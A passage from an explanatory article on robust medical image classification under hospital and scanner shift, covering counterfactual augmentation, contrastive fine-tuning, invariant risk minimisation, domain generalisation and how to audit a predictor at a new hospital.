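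Balancing also has limits. Discarding cases until all four groups were equal would reduce the pneumonia example from 2,000 patients to 400. Tan and colleagues note that the problem worsens when Z has many values, because the rarest value limits how much data remains, and that some of these methods don't extend naturally to continuous variables. When predicting deaths, even the best methods were right for fewer than half of the cases in the worst group. A developer with a recorded Z should probably start by balancing the groups, then add the conditional penalty if stress tests still show a problem.

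### Adding counterfactual images

Balancing works badly when a group has only a few cases, since a network can memorise them. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* where the view of the X-ray was almost enough to tell whether a patient had pleural effusion. They built the training set from NIH images as follows.

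| | Effusion | No effusion | Share with effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front to back | 31 | 5,053 | 0.6% |
| Back to front | 664 | 156 | 81.0% |

A generator can fill the small groups by producing a copy of each image in the other view. Each view would then have 695 images with effusion (31 + 664) and 5,209 without, so 11.8% of the images in each view would have effusion.

Xing and colleagues compared this with repeating cases from the rare groups and with ordinary augmentation, which cropped, rotated, recoloured or partly erased the images. They made the three enlarged training sets the same size and trained classifiers at three strengths of bias. They then generated the other view of each test image and counted how often the classifier's decision changed.

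| Training data | Decisions changed, weakest bias | Medium bias | Strongest bias | AUC on real images, strongest bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data only | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% | 0.703 |
| Rare groups repeated | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 0.734 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% | 0.714 |
| Counterfactual images added | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 0.712 |

Under the strongest bias, training on counterfactual images cut the rate of changed decisions from 0.593 to 0.115. Ordinary augmentation didn't help, presumably because none of its edits changes the view. The 0.593 is imprecise, since the rate varied widely between the five classifiers trained on different parts of the data, and a similar experiment gave 0.47. But the improvement is far too large to come from that variation alone.

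The classifier relied less on the view, but it was hardly better at telling real patients with effusion from those without. Its AUC rose from 0.703 to 0.712, a smaller gain than with repeated cases.

Xing and colleagues used one generator to make the training images and another to test the classifiers. With a single generator, a classifier could have appeared robust just because it had learned patterns specific to that generator's images. But both generators were trained on NIH images and built on the same causal assumptions, so they may share errors.

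The most serious of these assumptions is that there are no unrecorded common causes. If the generator has wrongly learned that bedside machines make lungs look hazier, as in the earlier example, training on its images would teach the classifier to ignore real signs of illness. Xing and colleagues can't rule this out, but they did check whether the hidden numbers representing each patient still contained information about the original view. The numbers did, since a simple classifier could identify the view from them with an AUC of 0.967, where 0.5 would mean that no information remained.

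Training a generator also takes a lot of data, but adapting an existing one takes much less. Xing and colleagues took a generator trained on Stanford's CheXpert images and adapted it with about 5,000 NIH images. It changed the view successfully 99.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a generator trained from scratch on the same NIH images.

Ibrahim and colleagues also used the deterministic, undirected and causal generators described under testing to make training data. They sampled CheXpert so that sex predicted effusion, then added one synthetic image with the opposite pattern for each real image. When the labels followed the pattern in 95% of cases, the classifier's AUC on unbiased data was 0.818 without synthetic images, 0.826 with deterministic counterfactuals, 0.840 with undirected ones and 0.843 with causal ones. When the pattern held in every case, even causal counterfactuals only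 raised the AUC from 0.503 to 0.527, barely better than guessing. The generators had been trained on the same biased data, which in this case contained no examples that could separate sex from disease.

The choice of generator mattered more for age, which the researchers hadn't tried to balance. For classifiers trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC, the gap in AUC between the best and worst age groups was 0.087 without synthetic images, 0.077 with undirected counterfactuals and 0.067 with causal ones. When the undirected generator removed an effusion, it also tended to make the patient look younger, which strengthened the link between age and disease.

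Counterfactuals were less useful when few images had labels, because altered copies of the same few patients' images add little variety. With labels for only 1% of images and no added bias, counterfactuals from the causal generator gave an AUC of 0.837, while new images from the same generator gave 0.872.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model on matched pairs

Many developers build predictors on a large pretrained model and lack the data or computing power to train one themselves. If they have pairs of images that show the same tissue under different conditions, they can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training briefly for a specific purpose. The pathology method SPECTRA, from *Contrastive fine-tuning*, does this with PLISM's matched slides:

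1. Choose two combinations of scanner and stain, and the same 900 tissue locations from each.
2. Take a patch from the first combination and compare its features with those of all 900 patches from the second.
3. Adjust the model so that the patch from the same location becomes the most similar and the other 899 become less similar.

This is contrastive learning. All 900 candidates come from the same scanner and stain, so the model can't find the match by recognising the scanner and has to use the tissue. SPECTRA trains small added components, less than 5% of the model's size, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training needs no diagnoses, and the models performed best after only 100 to 200 steps.

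SPECTRA's training excluded two scanners and three stains. In tests on conditions from this held-out group, seven models found the matching patch among 256 candidates on a different scanner 75–98% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. Across stains, the success rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The tissue locations were the same as in training, so these tests cover only new scanners and stains.

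Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models and examined how the features of one, Phikon-v2, changed. They grouped patches from five Dutch hospitals into clusters with similar features, then scored how well the clusters matched the hospitals and how well they matched tissue type (healthy or cancerous), where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. With fine-tuning, the hospital score fell from 0.46 to 0.01 and the tissue score rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning data.

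Both studies also tested whether the models remained useful for other tasks.

| Task | SPECTRA, seven models | Filiot and colleagues, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting gene activity from tissue | Better for all seven; correlation up by 0.002 to 0.017 | Better for nine; average correlation up from 0.398 to 0.411 |
| Predictions for whole slides | Better for all seven; AUC up by 0.009 to 0.038 | Better for all ten; average score up from 54.9 to 56.6 |
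| Combined ranking on tasks with small patches | Better for six | Better for eight, unchanged for one, worse for one |

Filiot and colleagues suggest that removing scanner and stain information makes the biological signal easier to use. The losses they found were small, with H0-mini slightly worse on small patches and GenBio-PathFM marginally worse at predicting gene activity. However, their paper doesn't describe how they trained the models, and they released only two of them, so other developers can't apply the method to their own.

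SPECTRA caused a clearer loss on TCGA-uniform, a test on images from a large US cancer archive. Scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. Each site code in that archive stands for one hospital and one type of cancer, so a model that recognises the site can guess the cancer. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from this shortcut, but the experiments can't rule out that the models lost useful biological information. The predicted probabilities also became less accurate for four of the seven models, so a developer should check them again after fine-tuning.

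Pairs with different stains come from neighbouring slices of tissue, so if the slices differ in a way that matters, the model learns to ignore a real difference.

Hospitals rarely have matched pairs of chest X-rays from different scanners. Counterfactual contrastive learning therefore pairs each real X-ray with a generated version showing how it would look from another scanner. Ordinary contrastive learning makes pairs by cropping or recolouring an image, which may not resemble a change of scanner. But if the generator also alters the anatomy, the model learns to ignore that anatomy.

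### Choosing the strength of a penalty

A stronger penalty (a larger λ) removes more of the shortcut, but beyond some point it also removes information about the disease. The developer shouldn't choose λ using data from the new hospital, because those data may not have labels yet and should stay unused until the final check. Average accuracy at the training hospitals is also a poor guide, because shortcuts raise it, so it tends to be highest with no penalty.

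Tan and colleagues chose their settings by the accuracy of the worst group in held-out data from the training sources. This is more sensible, but they found that it still predicted accuracy after the shift poorly. The group forecast described earlier uses more information. The developer trains a predictor for each of several values of λ, measures its accuracy in each group of held-out cases, and computes the forecast across the plausible range of shifts. Here are some made-up results for the pneumonia example.

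| λ | Agreeing cases | Conflicting cases | Forecast at 90% agreement | At 70% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 84.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 74% | 88.4% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

If agreement at the new hospital will be between 70% and 90%, λ = 1 has the best worst case, 85.2%. If it could be between 40% and 70%, λ = 10 is better. With only 200 conflicting cases, the standard error of the 74% is about 2 points, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

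The flip rate is a useful second measure if the test uses edits or a generator not used in training. The developer can also compute the conditional penalty on held-out cases and compare it with its value after shuffling the scanner labels among patients with the same diagnosis. If the two values are similar, the penalty has removed all the dependence detectable in the data, and there is little reason to increase λ further.

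Neither measure can show that the penalty is too strong, because a predictor that gives everyone the same answer has a flip rate of zero and a penalty of zero. In Veitch and colleagues' experiment with sentence pairs, a model trained with too much regularisation gave every pair the same label, and its accuracy on the worst group was 0. Before a predictor reaches that point, its predictions usually bunch together near the average rate of disease.

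Another sign is that accuracy falls on both agreeing and conflicting cases. Removing a shortcut should lower accuracy where scanner and disease agree and raise it where they conflict, as happens between λ = 0 and λ = 10 in the table. Between λ = 10 and λ = 100, both accuracies fall, which means the predictor is losing information about the disease itself. AUC among patients imaged on the same scanner is a more direct check. Knowing the scanner can't help rank these patients, so a penalty that removes only scanner information should not lower this AUC.

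In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of more than 82 studies, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) warn that enforcing invariance too strongly may suppress differences between patient groups or imaging protocols that matter for diagnosis. If accuracy falls in every group even with a small λ, the entry on the list may be wrong. For example, the scanner may be associated with severity, so removing information about the scanner also removes some information about severity. The developer should then record severity and compare only patients with similar severity, or reconsider whether the predictor should ignore the scanner at all.

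## Learning invariances from several hospitals or datasets instead of listing them

Every training method described so far requires the developer to name a factor, such as the scanner. An alternative requires only a record of which hospital or other environment each training case came from. If the link between a feature and the label differs between the training hospitals, it may well differ again at a new one, so the predictor should not rely on it. Domain generalisation is the aim of training on several environments to do well in an unseen one.

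Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with photographs of cows. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which suggests that grass isn't part of what makes an animal a cow. Shuffling the two collections together would hide this difference, so the first practical step is to record which source each case came from.

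### Searching for stable sets of variables

Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues mentioned at the start, applies this idea to named variables. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give a small example, loosely based on skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms:

- Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
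- X₃ = Y + noise
- X₄ = Y + noise

X₁, X₂ and each noise term have variance 1. Suppose we have data from two hospitals that differ only in the average of X₁, which is 2 higher at the second. The method has four steps:

1. List every subset of the four variables. There are 16, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, fit a rule that predicts Y at each hospital.
3. Keep the subsets whose rule and errors are the same at both hospitals.
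4. Report the variables that appear in every subset kept.

The subset that contains only X₃ fails. Its fitted slope is 0.75 at both hospitals, but Y and X₃ are both 2 higher on average at the second hospital, so the intercept there is 2 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5 higher. With X₁ alone, the slope is 1 and the intercept is the same at both hospitals, so that subset passes. All eight subsets that contain X₁ pass, and X₁ is the only variable they share.

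The method therefore correctly reports X₁ as a cause of Y, but it misses X₂ because X₂ did not differ between the hospitals. Data from a third hospital with a different average X₂ would rule out the subsets without X₂, and the method would then report both causes.

This caution suits a scientist who wants to avoid naming false causes, but it can produce a poor predictor. Suppose that at a new hospital X₁, X₂ and X₃ are each higher by some amount t, in addition to any changes caused by their effects on each other, while X₄ depends on Y as before. The mean squared errors there are as follows.

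| Variables used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X₁ and X₂ (both causes) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₁ (the reported cause) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

The reported cause is the worst choice at every t. Using all four variables is best until t reaches about 1.22, and after that using both causes plus the stable symptom is best.

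The method also requires the size of the errors to match between environments, so it would reject even the true cause in Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier example, where the noise in Y differs between the two settings. The number of subsets to test doubles with each added variable, and 40 variables give more than a trillion. Unrecorded common causes can also leave the method with nothing to report. When Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, no subset passed.

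### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues developed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for inputs like images, where single variables mean little. A network turns the input into learned features Φ(X), and a final step w turns those features into a prediction. The aim is to find features for which the same final step is best everywhere:

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best final step for Φ in every environment e

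Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and the sum runs over the training environments. For squared error and cross-entropy, the condition means that cases with the same features have the same average label in every environment. If the features describe a hazy patch at the base of one lung, the share of patients with that patch who have pneumonia should be the same at every hospital.

Solving this exactly would mean finding the best final step for every environment each time the features change. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

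Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the whole predictor, and w is a single number that multiplies its output. A slope of zero means that scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment.

Their earlier example, where X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂ and σ² is 10 in one setting and 20 in the other, shows how this works. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both settings gives a weight of about 0.06 to X₁ and 0.94 to X₂. The two errors add up to 1.9. The slope is 0.59 in the first setting and −0.59 in the second, so the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.69. For any predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the slope is

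2σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + 2b²

This is zero for both values of σ² only if b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The predictor must then use X₁ alone or output zero for everyone, and using X₁ gives the lower error. But the two errors for X₁ add up to 30, so the ordinary solution still has the lower total unless λ is above about 41, and a weak penalty would change little.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green, with colour agreeing with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

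| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training relied mostly on colour and did far worse than guessing when the link between colour and label reversed. IRM largely ignored colour, although no one had specified colour as the problem. But a developer who had listed colour as something to ignore could have removed it and reached 73.0%. The experiment also suited IRM unusually well, because the two training environments differed only in how strongly colour predicted the label.

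### How a comparison between environments fails

IRM may need more environments than a developer has. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in a linear setting, features that are invariant across the training environments are invariant everywhere if there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments, where d is the number of dimensions of the representation and r is the number of independent directions it keeps. If d is 10, the condition requires more than 7 environments when r is 5 and more than 19 when r is 1. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks, though two environments were enough in some of their experiments.

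The training environments must also differ in ways that reveal which relationships are unstable. In Kostin and colleagues' example, the best rule using all four variables is the same at both training hospitals, because only X₁ differs between them. IRM therefore keeps the symptom X₃ and gives the same predictor as ordinary training, so the error at the new hospital grows with t². Chest drains pose the same problem if every training hospital uses them for collapsed lungs.

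Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help, since the parts have the same distribution. Splitting it by some variable creates differences, but it can introduce new spurious associations and destroy the stable relationship the developer wants to find.

Small samples cause errors even when the environments are suitable. In the coloured-digits experiment, IRM's predictor was furthest from invariant at extreme outputs, and Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this is because few images produced such outputs. Large networks can also fit every training case perfectly. Rescaling their outputs then cannot reduce the loss in any environment, so IRM's penalty is zero whatever features they use.

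The penalty is also weaker than the condition it stands in for, because it checks only one slope per environment. As a made-up example, a predictor gives half the patients a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.8.

| Predicted probability | Actual rate at hospital A | Actual rate at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 77% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 85% |

With cross-entropy loss, the errors in the two rows cancel out at each hospital, so both slopes and the penalty are zero, apart from rounding. Yet a prediction of 0.6 means something quite different at A than at B. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, cite earlier work in which IRMv1 fails at some levels of label noise for a related reason, which is that it replaces the original problem with this looser one. They avoided those levels in their own experiments.

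### The right condition depends on the causal structure

Even a perfect solution to the IRM problem can be the wrong goal. Wang and Veitch begin with an eye-screening tool that performed differently across 11 clinics in Thailand, partly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. They treat such factors as a hidden variable Z that affects the image but not the disease. They assume a hidden common cause links Z to the disease, and that only the distribution of this common cause varies between clinics.

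They prove that only three families of causal graph fit these assumptions, and that a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy a different condition in each.

| Family | Example | What must be the same in every environment |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal: the label influences the input | Eye disease from a photograph | The features, among cases with the same label |
| Confounded outcome: the input influences the label, and so does the common cause | Whether readers find a review helpful | The features overall |
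| Confounded descendant: the input contains causes and effects of the label, and the common cause influences those causes | Disease from a large set of medical tests | The label, among cases with the same features |

The first two conditions resemble those that Veitch and colleagues derived for a recorded Z, but here the developer needs to know only the environment. IRM is a looser form of the third. It generally has no solution in an anticausal task where the disease is more common in some places than in others, because the same image features then imply different probabilities of disease.

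Wang and Veitch tested this with a simplified version of the coloured digits. One binary feature, which stands in for shape, agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Another, which stands in for colour, agrees 80% to 95% of the time in the four training environments and 10% in the test environment. They also made one label's share range from 10% to 90% across the training environments. IRM still used the colour feature, and the predictor they report would be right in only 42.5% of test cases. When they first weighted the training cases so that each label was equally common in every environment, IRM produced a predictor that relied on the shape feature and reached the best possible accuracy, 75%.

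In a second experiment, they kept the same agreement rates but made the stable feature a cause of the label. Ordinary IRM now worked, but the weighted version learned to give every case the same output. Weighting by label had reduced the stable feature's agreement with the label from 75% in all four training environments to 61% in two of them and 72% in the other two.

Developers often balance labels as a routine step, but doing so with IRM assumes a direction of causation. The pneumonia predictor is anticausal and its training hospitals have very different prevalences, so plain IRM would be the wrong choice. It would be better to match the features of patients with the same diagnosis, or to use IRM with balanced labels. The developer still needs causal judgement, but about the task as a whole instead of each possible change.

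### How many hospitals are enough

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many hospitals a developer must sample from a larger family to find a predictor that does well at nearly all of them, without using a causal graph. They assume that the training hospitals are drawn at random from the family and that some predictor in the class under consideration has reasonably low error at every hospital in it.

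The answer depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. Suppose an error of 30% is acceptable. The class of predictors shatters a group of hospitals if, for every way of dividing the group into "good" and "bad" hospitals, the class contains a predictor whose error is clearly below 30% at all the good ones and above 30% at all the bad ones. The dimension is the size of the largest group the class can shatter. A high value means that a predictor's success at some hospitals implies little about how it will do at the others.

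With n training hospitals and dimension D, the share of new hospitals where the error is unacceptable is at most on the order of D/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Dwork and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no method can do much better in general. If D is 5, keeping that share to 10% would take about 50 hospitals, ignoring unspecified constants and logarithmic factors.

The dimension can grow with the flexibility of the predictor, so the guarantee may be useless for a large network. But if every hospital closely resembles one of a few representative hospitals, the dimension is at most the number of representatives.

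If a finished predictor fails at 10% of hospitals, the chance that it passes at all n hospitals picked at random is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. So even a fixed predictor has to pass at 29 randomly picked hospitals before we can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than 10% of all hospitals. Zech and colleagues had two training hospitals and one external source.

The bound applies to the method that chooses the predictor with the lowest error at its worst training hospital. Dwork and colleagues explain why minimizing average error is not enough. If one predictor is wrong 30% of the time at every hospital, and another is never wrong at half the hospitals but wrong 50% of the time at the rest, ordinary training picks the second because its average error is only 25%.

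Choosing a predictor by its performance at the worst hospital does not remove shortcuts. In the coloured-digits data, colour is right at least 80% of the time in both training environments, and shape at most 75%. A developer who judged by the worst training environment would still choose colour, and the predictor would fail when the link between colour and label reversed. The guarantee covers only new hospitals from the same family as the training ones.

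### What the benchmarks found

Researchers have proposed many methods of this kind, but the results on real data have mostly been disappointing. Nastl and Hardt (2024) summarise earlier results in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*. Rosenfeld and colleagues found major failures of IRM, and others proposed several modified versions in response. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of IRM, ran extensive experiments on image datasets and found that no domain-generalisation method consistently beat ordinary training. Gardner and colleagues found much the same for tabular data in 2023.

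Nastl and Hardt tested the underlying idea more directly, by asking whether predictors that use only causes of the label do better in new places. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several environments. Using published research and a medical practitioner's advice, they sorted the variables of each task into groups. For diabetes, where the environments were racial groups, these were:

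- causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status
- arguably causal: the causal ones plus obesity, diet, exercise and others that diabetes may also influence
- anticausal: high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and others that diabetes makes more likely

They trained about 42,000 models of many types, chose the best by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, and tested those in new environments.

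| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| All variables against causal ones, accuracy in new environments | All variables were at least as good, within error bars, in 16 of 16 tasks |
| Fall in accuracy from old to new environments | Significantly smaller with all variables in 7 of 16 |
| Adding anticausal variables to the causal ones | Better in new environments in 5 of 5 |
| IRM and four other causal methods | No better than ordinary models with arguably causal variables in 8 of 8 |
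| Invariant causal prediction | Reported any causes at all in only 1 of 6 |

The causal groups were often very small. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt counted five of 7,491 variables as causal. In seven tasks, models with only the causal variables often did little more than predict the more common label. The study therefore partly tests how much accuracy is lost by discarding information. But Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of variables for each task, and almost none did significantly better than using all of them. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. The variable worth removing there was the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

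Nastl and Hardt point out that these results don't contradict the theory. Predicting from causes alone helps when the other variables change a lot, as in Kostin and colleagues' example, and the benchmark results suggest that many real shifts are milder than that.

### Do the benchmarks contain the shifts that matter?

One possible reply is that few benchmarks include a shortcut that reverses. The five tasks with anticausal variables give mixed evidence on this. In two of them, these variables did extremely badly on their own in new environments, so some of their links to the target were unstable. But the instability was not bad enough to make them harmful, since adding them to the causal variables helped in all five tasks.

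Nastl and Hardt also offer a theoretical explanation for the success of ordinary training. They argue that if every environment is a reweighted version of the others, with no type of case missing, the classifier with the lowest error in one has the lowest error in all. This is true when the weights depend only on the input, but not when they also depend on the label. In the coloured digits, every combination of shape, colour and label occurs in every environment, yet the best training classifier is far worse than guessing in the test environment. So the explanation applies to a hospital with a different mix of ages, but not to one where the link between scanner and disease reverses.

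Tan and colleagues' comparison of training methods weakens the reply. The comparison reversed the link between source and label, and matching features across sources still did not help.

Wang and Veitch argue that researchers often test the wrong methods. In their view, most tasks in the popular benchmarks are anticausal, but tests often leave out methods that match features among cases with the same label. They cite a study in which such methods consistently beat those that match features regardless of label.

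Researchers disagree about which tasks are anticausal. Arjovsky and colleagues' paper ends with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom argues that most image classification is causal because the labels come from people who looked at the pictures. Castro and colleagues' editing test supports this argument, except where the labels come from biopsies or blood tests. Where the argument holds, ordinary training with plenty of varied data should do well.

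Nastl and Hardt conclude that advocates of causal methods now have to supply real datasets where the methods succeed. They suggest candidates, including predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change of records system. Fine-tuning on matched scans did improve the large pretrained pathology models, but their developers already knew that the scanner and stain were what differed.

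### What a few labelled cases add

Kostin and colleagues ask a more practical question. Suppose the developer has plenty of data from old hospitals and a few labelled cases from the new one. Causal knowledge, even if incomplete, gives a list of candidate sets of variables, and the developer trains one predictor on the old data for each set. In Kostin and colleagues' procedure, the developer then uses the new cases in two steps:

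1. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ too much from those of a simple model trained only on the new cases. If none is left, use the simple model.
2. Combine the remaining candidates into one predictor, discard those too far from it, and repeat until the list stops shrinking.

The first step protects against doing much worse than if the old data were ignored. The second step needs a number of new cases roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of remaining candidates, divided by the gap in error between good and bad candidates. Kostin and colleagues also prove that, with two candidates, no method can reliably pick the better one if there are too few cases for the size of the gap.

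In the four-variable example, the gap between the model with all variables and the model without the unstable symptom is 0.056 at t = 1 and 0.83 at t = 3. Telling the two models apart takes about 15 times as many cases at t = 1, but choosing the wrong one there also does a fifteenth of the harm.

The simulations used four or eight labelled cases from the new hospital. When the shift was large, the procedure found the stable variables even when it started from all 16 subsets of variables, with no causal knowledge. When the shift was small, it correctly kept all the variables. Causal knowledge helped most for shifts of intermediate size, where four cases were too few to rule out the bad candidates and a shorter list of candidates led to smaller errors. The guarantees cover linear models with named variables, so they are only suggestive for images.

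### Comparison with a written list

| | Written list | Comparing environments |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One source can be enough for edits; weights and penalties need a record of each listed variable | Several varied sources, with the source of each case recorded |
| Causal judgement | For the task and for each entry | For the task as a whole |
| Can catch | Shortcuts that are the same at every training hospital; changes that have not happened yet | Differences that nobody thought of |
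| Misses | Whatever nobody named | Whatever does not vary between the training sources |

A radiologist could put chest drains on the list of invariances without seeing any data from a second hospital. Nobody thought of the inverted colours in the Mount Sinai images in advance, but comparing the emergency department with the wards could have exposed them.

Wang and Veitch's theory gives one reason to list invariances instead of learning them from several environments. They prove that training a model to give the same output under every irrelevant edit would produce the best invariant predictor under any of the three causal structures, though no developer can fully reach this ideal. Comparing environments only approximates this ideal, and only if the developer picks the right condition.

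A developer with data from two or three hospitals should start by listing the invariances, since neither the theory nor the experiments give much reason to expect a method like IRM to find the right ones from so few sources. With dozens of hospitals, ordinary training on all of them is a strong starting point, and the developer can compare predictors by their performance at their worst hospital as well as their average performance.

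Data from several hospitals can also help improve the list. The developer could train one predictor in the ordinary way and another with a penalty that matches features across hospitals among patients with the same diagnosis. The developer could then show a radiographer the images on which the two predictors disagree most. The radiographer may recognise what these images have in common and add it to the list.

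## Checking the predictions in a new hospital

The last of the six steps is to compare the forecasts with the predictor's results at a hospital that contributed nothing to the list, the tests or the training. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) warns against a common but weaker check, cross-validation on patients pooled from several scanners. Pooling includes data from the test scanner in every training fold, which can hide errors even though no test labels are used in training.

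The analyst should also write down the forecasts before seeing any results. Two hospitals always differ in something, so anyone who already knows that sensitivity fell can find a plausible reason for the drop.

### One forecast for each entry

A single accuracy forecast for the whole hospital may not distinguish the shortcut predictor from the invariant predictor. In the earlier example where 10% of patients had pneumonia, both were right for 84% of patients. For each entry on the list, the analyst should therefore forecast a number that would be different if the predictor relied on that entry. The made-up forecasts below are for the invariant predictor, which had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 84%.

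| Entry | Forecast | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Sensitivity of 80% on the fixed machine and on the portable one | 10 points lower on either |
| Tubes and drains | Sensitivity of 80% among patients without them | 10 points lower |
| Image processing | At most 2% of decisions change when the new software processes the same exposures | More than 5% change |
| Prevalence | 36% of alarms are correct if 10% of patients have pneumonia, 21% if 5% do | A share far from the figure for the prevalence actually found |
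| Labelling policy | The hospital's labels match those of an independent panel for 95% of images | Below 90% |
| Other differences | Specificity of 84% in every group | 5 points lower in any group |

The forecast for prevalence is a rule rather than a single number, so a wrong guess about the patient mix doesn't count against the predictor. The limits in the last column depend on how much harm the errors would do. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for finding groups of patients for whom a model's performance has dropped. The method similarly requires an expert to choose the smallest group and the smallest drop that matter before the search begins.

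Sensitivity and specificity within groups are better for this purpose than accuracy or the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. As *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) explains, accuracy and F1 depend on prevalence, so they can change even when the predictor works as well as before. AUC can stay the same when the predictor works worse, because it ignores the alarm threshold. In tests reported in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, AUC fell much less than F1 when networks moved to another hospital's images, and one network caught only 0.1% of the positive cases there.

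With six forecasts and a 5% chance of a false miss on each, the chance of at least one false miss is about 26%. The analyst should therefore decide in advance which misses would stop the hospital from using the predictor.

### How many cases the check needs

Suppose the analyst wants to know whether sensitivity on the fixed machine is really p₀ = 80% or has fallen to some lower value p₁. For a 5% chance of a false miss and an 80% chance of noticing a real one, the number of pneumonia patients needed is about

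n = (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

In the example, only 4% of the hospital's patients have pneumonia and an X-ray from the fixed machine, so the number of consecutive patients is 25 times the number in this group.

| True sensitivity | Pneumonia patients needed | Consecutive patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | 900 |
| 70% | 137 | about 3,400 |
| 75% | 527 | about 13,200 |

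A few dozen sick patients can reveal a serious shortcut, but not a mild decline in sensitivity. To reduce labelling, the analyst can pick past patients with confirmed pneumonia, since sensitivity is measured only on sick patients. This works only if the hospital confirmed the diagnosis by some means other than the X-ray. Otherwise, the sample would leave out the cases that radiologists missed.

The forecast has error too. If the 80% comes from 100 patients at the old hospitals and the new hospital supplies 137, the standard error of the difference is √(0.16/100 + 0.16/137), or about 5 points. A gap of less than 10 points could therefore be due to chance.

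### Eleven liver predictors on an unfamiliar scanner

*How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how uncertain such checks can be. The study collected liver MRI scans of 610 patients from three Chinese centres and four scanners, with the stage of scarring confirmed under the microscope. Nine teams' predictors and two baselines were trained on images from two makers' scanners. They were then tested on 120 other patients scanned on those makers' machines, and on 70 patients from a centre and scanner absent from the training data.

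For detecting cirrhosis, the most severe stage, the typical 95% confidence interval for the AUC was 0.17 wide on the familiar scanners and 0.29 wide on the new one. On the new scanner, 14 of the 22 intervals included 0.5, the AUC expected from random guessing. For detecting the mildest stage, which only five of the 70 patients had, the typical interval was 0.52 wide.

When the predictors used all the scans, including those with contrast dye, the AUC for cirrhosis fell by a median of 0.196 on the new scanner. Part of this fall came from a difference in the patients' disease stages. Among patients without cirrhosis, 41 of 57 in the familiar test set had the mildest stage, compared with five of 23 at the new centre, and mild cases are the easiest to tell from cirrhosis. Liu and colleagues therefore reweighted the familiar patients to match the new centre's mix of stages. The difference in stages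 accounted for a median fall of 0.060, leaving 0.137 for differences in centre, scanner, field strength, scanning protocol and anything else.

Two radiologists also read the same scans. The AUC of the more experienced one fell from 0.818 to 0.667, and that of the other from 0.736 to 0.639, so the new scans were harder for people as well. The median predictor's AUC fell by 0.196, which was 0.044 more than the first radiologist's and 0.098 more than the second's. Attributing the whole drop to the predictors would therefore overstate their share of it by a factor of two or more. Some predictors did fail badly, though. The one with the highest AUC on the familiar scanners fell from 0.862 to 0.494 on the new one.

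### Splitting a drop into parts

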